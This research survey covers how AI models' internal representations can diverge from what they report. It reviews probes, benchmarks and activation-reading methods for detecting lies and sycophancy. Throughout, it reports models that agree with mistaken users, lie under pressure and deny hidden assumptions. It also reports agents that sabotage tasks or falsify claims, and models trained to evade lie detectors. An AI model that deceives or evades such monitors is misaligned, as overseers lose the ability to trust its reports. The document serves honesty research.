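*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models still represent the truth when they agree with a mistaken user. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with correct and mistaken opinions. The top heads in the two rankings had a median overlap of 67%. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69%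 to 70%. These heads therefore seem to help the model resist a mistaken user.

This does not show that the model represents the error each time it agrees with the user. Pandey's ranking of heads averages over many prompts, and Gemma usually did not agree, so the signal could be weakest on the questions where it did agree.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, avoided this problem by studying only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but switched its answer to when the user named a wrong option. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two models of similar size. The researchers copied activations at the last position of the prompt from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama, this began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, although the model did not retrieve an answer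 until layer 17. The opinion had therefore reached the last position before retrieval began.

The attention heads that retrieve the answer encoded the right option when the user gave no opinion, and the option the user favored when the user gave one. So the opinion seems to redirect the retrieval itself, rather than make the model override a right answer it has already retrieved. But switching off a few heads that carry the opinion removed most of Llama's sycophancy and hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary questions, so the model can still find the right answer.

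A user can also object without naming another answer, for example by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Such objections involved a largely different set of heads, several of which encoded the original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. But the model had already written it, so the heads may encode what the model wrote earlier, whether or not it is true.

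Post-training may also change how models represent their sycophantic answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested whether they could detect answers that a model had changed to match the user's opinion. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the post-trained versions, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62, respectively. A probe trained on sycophantic answers still detected them almost perfectly in the larger post-trained model, so its activations still distinguished these answers, but differently from how they distinguished ordinary true and false statements.

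These results are compatible with Pandey's, because the same attention heads can write different directions for different tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in representation may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. But their comparison shows only that the two changes occur together.

### Training that reduces sycophancy

Post-training can also make models more truthful. Meta built Llama 3.3 70B from the same pretrained weights as Llama 3.1 70B but updated the post-training, and Pandey found about a tenth as much sycophancy in the newer model. Pandey also used DPO to train two models against sycophancy, which reduced it by 93% in Mistral 7B and by 46% in Gemma 2 2B. The shared heads persisted in Llama 3.3. In Mistral and Gemma, probes transferred between false statements and mistaken opinions about as well as they had before the DPO training.

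Pandey describes this kind of training as masking the sycophancy circuit without removing it. But the heads in this circuit help models resist mistaken users, so there is little reason to want them removed. The training may instead have made the answer depend more on a signal the model already had. Removing that signal raised sycophancy more in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.1, as we would expect if this explanation were right, but a model that starts out less sycophantic also has more room for an increase.

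### Weighing evidence or playing a role

Approval may also be less important than these explanations assume. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose that models revise their answers in response to claims from any source, but give the user's claims too much weight. In tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they deferred to the user.

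Models that deferred less to users also deferred less to reliable sources. In a test that mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. In smaller open models, removing the weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

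If a model treats the user's claim as evidence, it may come to represent the claim as true, so that its answer matches what it represents. However, the experiment with the grader does not rule out that approval played a part in training. A model can learn to agree because agreement earned rewards, and then keep agreeing even when the user cannot see the answer. Models also do not always weigh a user's claim sensibly. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference.

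The model may also represent what a character would say. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa, while information unrelated to the conversation is mostly unaffected. This would make sense if the conversation led the model to adopt a role. A truth probe might then partly detect what the current character would assert, and an agreeable assistant character might share the user's mistake.

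Another experiment by Ying and colleagues suggests that not every role has this effect. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements and trained a probe to pick out those that broke the instruction, which were the true ones. On ordinary statements, the probe mostly ranked true and false the wrong way round (AUROC of about 0.28). It had apparently learned to detect factual truth, so the model's activations still distinguished true from false in the dishonest role. Von Klinski and colleagues' probes may have had trouble with the conspiracy theorist because a character who sincerely holds a false belief doesn't need that distinction, whereas a dishonest character needs it to choose its lies.

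## How can a gap between represented and reported beliefs be detected?

To detect such a gap, researchers need an estimate of what the model represents that is independent of the statement they are testing. If a shop's chatbot says that an oven has a quick-start button, that statement alone can't show whether the model represents the claim as true. The estimate has to come from the model's answers to other questions, its activations, or knowledge of how it was trained.

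Testing a detector raises the same difficulty, because measuring how many lies it catches requires statements that researchers know the model represented as false. Cooney points out that this is circular, since establishing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. A test collection can include only lies that some other method has exposed, and these may be easier to catch than the rest. Cooney counts any false statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

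### Comparing answers with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt in each example gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these prompts include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to supply statistics, and to stand by a false claim the model made earlier.

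The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model converts every response into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%", and a program compares the values. A statement that differs from the belief counts as a lie, so a model that states a mistaken belief counts as inaccurate but honest.

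The share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures do not describe current ones. Models trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but score lower on honesty (−0.60).

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can raise it by being evasive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude's results must have been evasions or cases where it had no consistent belief. The automatic labels are also imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic labels 86.4% of the time.

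A more basic weakness is that the neutral answer, which MASK treats as the model's belief, is also a report. If post-training taught a model to repeat the same falsehood everywhere, its neutral and pressured answers would match, and MASK would count it as honest. Political censorship is a realistic example. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive questions, and uses such answers to test probes.

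The opposite mistake, finding a gap where none exists, is also possible because the pressure may change what the model represents. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but asking a model to play a role might have a similar effect.

### Asking the model whether it lied

A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using about 200,000 examples from eight model families across 12 settings. Some settings came from MASK. In others, models pretended to be bad at chess or invented reasons for an answer they had taken from a hint.

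Researchers first labelled lies by simple signs, such as an answer that changed under pressure. They then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were probably random variation, since a model may give a different answer the second time whatever the user says.

Without special training, Qwen3-235B identified lies in transcripts of its own conversations with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Smaller models were near chance. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had. This suggests that they judged the transcript much as an outside reader would, rather than looking up a private record of what they had believed. In some settings, any reader of the full transcript could see that the model had been instructed to lie.

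Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question correctly. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than before training. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability also detected another, but training on factual lies did not improve detection in role-play. The models had apparently learned the features of each setting.

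There may also have been no single pattern to learn across these cases. When a model picks an answer because of a hint and then gives a different reason, it may have no access to the real cause. In one scenario, the model plays a spokesperson for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and a manager wants to talk about packaging. A model that blames the packaging may be lying, or it may represent only what a spokesperson would say.

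Training a model to be honest in the first place worked better in an earlier comparison. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got the best results from fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. Cooney suggested going further by using reinforcement learning to train models to confess when asked whether they lied, but did not test this.

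### Models trained to give known wrong answers

Researchers can train a gap into a model so that they don't have to guess what it believes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a mistaken rule if it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The model should call 23 + 45 = 68 true for Alice and false for Bob, and do the reverse for 23 + 45 = 78. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

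They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model gives, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ in Bob's prompts, so testing there shows which one the probe learned. In the most demanding test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest, because people can usually check only a very capable model's easier answers.

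Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the lost accuracy a probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his prompts. On the hard questions, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. The activations therefore often still represented the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

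The main danger is choosing the wrong layer. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe beat chance by at least 95% as much as the best layer's probe did. They could identify this layer without using Bob's prompts.

The fine-tuning also made detection easier than it might be after ordinary post-training. For most of the models, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights, the best method's average recovery across the models they compared fell from 76% to 69%. Using varied prompts lowered recovery from 87% to 83% in Mistral 7B.

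They also tried a detector that doesn't need the correct answers to Bob's prompts. It learns the usual pattern of probe outputs across all the layers on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far each new pattern is from it. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. It did less well on three datasets where the model's answers for Bob and Alice differed little, which suggests that it responded to the change in behaviour and not only to the name. But an unusual pattern doesn't prove that an answer is false.

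These experiments show that a probe can recover the truth when a model's output follows another rule, provided that rule is like Bob's. They don't show that the model was lying. Several of the datasets ask what Bob thinks, so a false answer correctly reports what he thinks.

### Probes for deception

Other probes are designed to detect deception itself. In the best-known design, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instruct a model to be either honest or deceptive, give it factual statements, and train a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions. The probe's score for a new response is an average over its tokens, and the response is flagged if the score exceeds a threshold, usually set so that only 1% of ordinary, harmless responses would be flagged.

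Cooney reports that the original work claimed to detect at least 96% of deceptive responses at this threshold. In Cooney's replication, that result depended on an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, detection fell to 73.2%.

Cooney then compared this probe with three other detectors:

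- The "Did you lie?" probe asks the model that question after its response and reads the activations where it answers yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions method asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the response, and trains a classifier on how strongly the model leans towards "yes" for each.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation along with the model's written reasoning.

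The first test used trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, with instructions or situations that led them to answer falsely. The second used 13 models fine-tuned to hide something. One assumed that every user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning included both the assumption and the decision to deny it.

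The table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest responses it labels honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
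| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance on trained lies, but its AUROC was still 0.75. The probe tended to score lies higher than honest responses, but its threshold was in the wrong place. If the scores for lies and honest responses followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the probe would still be a poor detector.

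The judge reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates how well it would work in general, because Cooney kept only the cases in which the written reasoning revealed the belief. A model that kept its belief out of its reasoning would be harder to catch. Training also wasn't the only cause of the drop in the table. When Cooney used instructions to produce the behaviour about the user's gender, two of the three methods in the table were again near chance, but the "Did you lie?" probe worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

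All four detectors worked better on more capable models in the trivia test, which covered 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It's unclear whether this also holds for lies a model learned in training.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are also harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, in two Llama models, a detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but spontaneous deception with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.72. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, so an average over all of them would have hidden the detector's poor performance on spontaneous deception.

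### What the probes respond to

Von Klinski and colleagues investigated why probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. One character is an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. In the first version of the test, the false answer came after an instruction to play the astronomer and the true answer came after an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could pass by detecting the instruction. In the second version, both answers came after the astronomer instruction.

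They also tested whether probes can distinguish correct answers from ones that follow instructions. They asked the model for a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put its answer in square brackets. They then compared "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction, with "(13)", which is correct but uses the wrong brackets. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Brackets test |
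|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Paired true and false chat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the older probes in the table ranked false answers above true ones when both followed the same instruction, and all of them did so on the brackets test. In their training data, the honest responses were also the ones that did what the model was supposed to do, so the probes had learned to detect compliance. The "Are you a helpful AI?" probe, the kind that Wen and colleagues used after RLHF, barely beat chance even in the easier version. This is another reason to give little weight to its failure in their experiment.

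The researchers trained the new probe partly on questions the model was told to answer falsely, to separate truth from compliance, so its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising. The role-play results are better evidence, because those characters were not in the probe's training data. But other confusions may remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar tests, yet scored 0.171 on role-play with the same instruction.

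*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model trained with rewards to answer falsely. At the final layer, truth probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied ranked nearly everything backwards, with an AUROC near zero, while probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000. However, fitting the better probe requires labelled examples of the deception it is meant to detect.

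Training probes on larger and more varied datasets may help. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate monitoring model flagged or the agent itself reported when asked. In another test, the probes classified whether a model's answer under pressure matched the belief it had stated without pressure, so the ground truth was again one of the model's own reports.

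### Forecasts and the reasoning behind them

Forecasting avoids part of this problem, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe on their forecasting model gave better-calibrated probabilities than the model wrote, but was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. They repeated the comparison on two models that had not been trained for their forecasting task.

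| Model | Stated ECE | Probe ECE | Stated AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes may have had an unfair advantage when the model's reasoning already contained its answer or probability. With these cases removed, the AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

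These results show that the models stated worse probabilities than a probe could produce from their activations, but not that the models believed the probe's probabilities. The probe was trained on thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong, so part of its calibration came from those labels.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflected the evidence behind a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the change in the stated probability with the change in the wording of the reasoning. In 460 of 1,303 cases the probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those (23%) the wording changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

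That 23% is a rough estimate of hidden influence. Each probability was an average over three runs, so some of the shifts may be due to chance. The measure of wording compared whole texts by the words and characters they shared, so it could miss a change in one decisive sentence.

The forecaster's reasoning mentioned the influence of evidence much more often when the researchers had added that evidence. They inserted one fabricated article into each of 489 prompts. In 81.2% of cases, the forecast followed the article and the reasoning cited it. In only 2.5%, the forecast followed the article but the reasoning didn't mention it. A reader of the reasoning could have found the article's influence in most of these forecasts, though the model gave far too much weight to a fabricated source.

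The researchers then checked whether a probe detected the changes. Across both experiments, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability 83.6% of the time, compared with about half by chance. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the figure was 78.5%. Sarfati and colleagues therefore call the probe a "lie detector", but leaving an article out of the reasoning is not a false statement, and the model may have been unable to tell which article mattered.

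A further experiment suggests that the reasoning can be incomplete because much of the forecast is already settled when the model begins to explain it. The experiment gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section, which made it answer immediately. The model gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, with nearly the same confidence, and its accuracy on the main test set was only 1.9 percentage points lower than with reasoning.

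### Turning activations into words

A researcher uses a probe to test for one thing chosen in advance. Other methods try to show what a model represents without requiring that choice. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues look for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts with the small part of the brain's activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

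MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which measures how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change in response to a small change in each input. If an activation generally makes a word more likely later, the lens links it to that word, even if the model doesn't write the word this time.

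The lens could reveal that concepts such as "missing" or "false" are active in a chatbot while it praises a product. But a concept can be active without the model treating any claim about it as true. For example, "Paris" and "France" would presumably be active for both a true and a false statement about where Paris is. The lens also finds representations by their effect on the model's words, so it could miss information that the model rarely expresses, and some gaps consist of such information.

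Another approach trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a model an activation oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how one works:

1. The researcher runs a text through the model under study and records one activation for each token, all from the same layer.
2. A copy of that model, fine-tuned for the purpose, receives these activations in place of ordinary tokens, together with a question in plain English.
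3. The copy writes an answer based on the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on varied tasks. They report that the oracles worked on unfamiliar kinds of input and matched or outperformed other leading methods at auditing models.

Later tests were less encouraging. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of publicly released oracles in which about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. One cause was that nobody had trained the oracles to be calibrated. An oracle's answer can also omit a concept that the activations contain, so an omission does not show that the concept is absent.

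An oracle's answer is a report by a language model, so it can be wrong or overconfident. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only an answer that most of them share, though this can't remove an error that the oracle makes every time.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector can do well on a test with equal numbers of false and honest reports and still give mostly false alarms in use, where false reports may be rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's reports are false, meaning that they contradict what the model represents, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of honest reports. Among 10,000 reports, 100 are false and 9,900 are honest. The detector flags 95 of the false ones and 495 of the honest ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

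In general, if b is the share of false reports, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·f]

When false reports are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. If 1% of reports were false and the Goldowsky-Dill probe wrongly flagged 1% of true reports, 49% of its alarms would be correct at the originally claimed detection rate of 96%. At Cooney's corrected rate of 73.2%, the probe would miss far more lies, but its alarms would be almost as reliable, with 43% correct.

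AUROC can hide these problems because it averages over all thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. Yet the probe detected only 56.8% of the runs with falsified claims at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. If 1% of runs contained falsified claims, 22% of alarms would be correct at the 2% rate and 16% at the 1% rate. The share is lower at the stricter threshold because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the detections. The true shares would probably be lower than these estimates, since the false-alarm rates are for single turns and a run can have many turns.

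This probe could not have measured the agent's beliefs, because the runs came from Google's Gemini, whose activations are not public. The researchers instead fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations as it processed them. That may be enough to catch fabricated results, but it does not compare a report with what the reporting model represents.

A detector can also become unreliable after deployment if a model is trained against it, because the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines this risk.

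Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. In the example with 1% false reports, adding a second detector with the same rates and independent errors, and raising an alarm only when both flag a report, would increase the share of correct alarms from 16% to 78%. The pair would catch 90% of false reports instead of 95%. Mallen and colleagues make the same point about probes, which can be useful even when they are no more accurate than the model's answers, as long as their errors are different. A probe and a check of the facts in the prompt, such as the shop's product data, should share fewer errors than two probes trained on similar examples from the same layer, which would probably share many.
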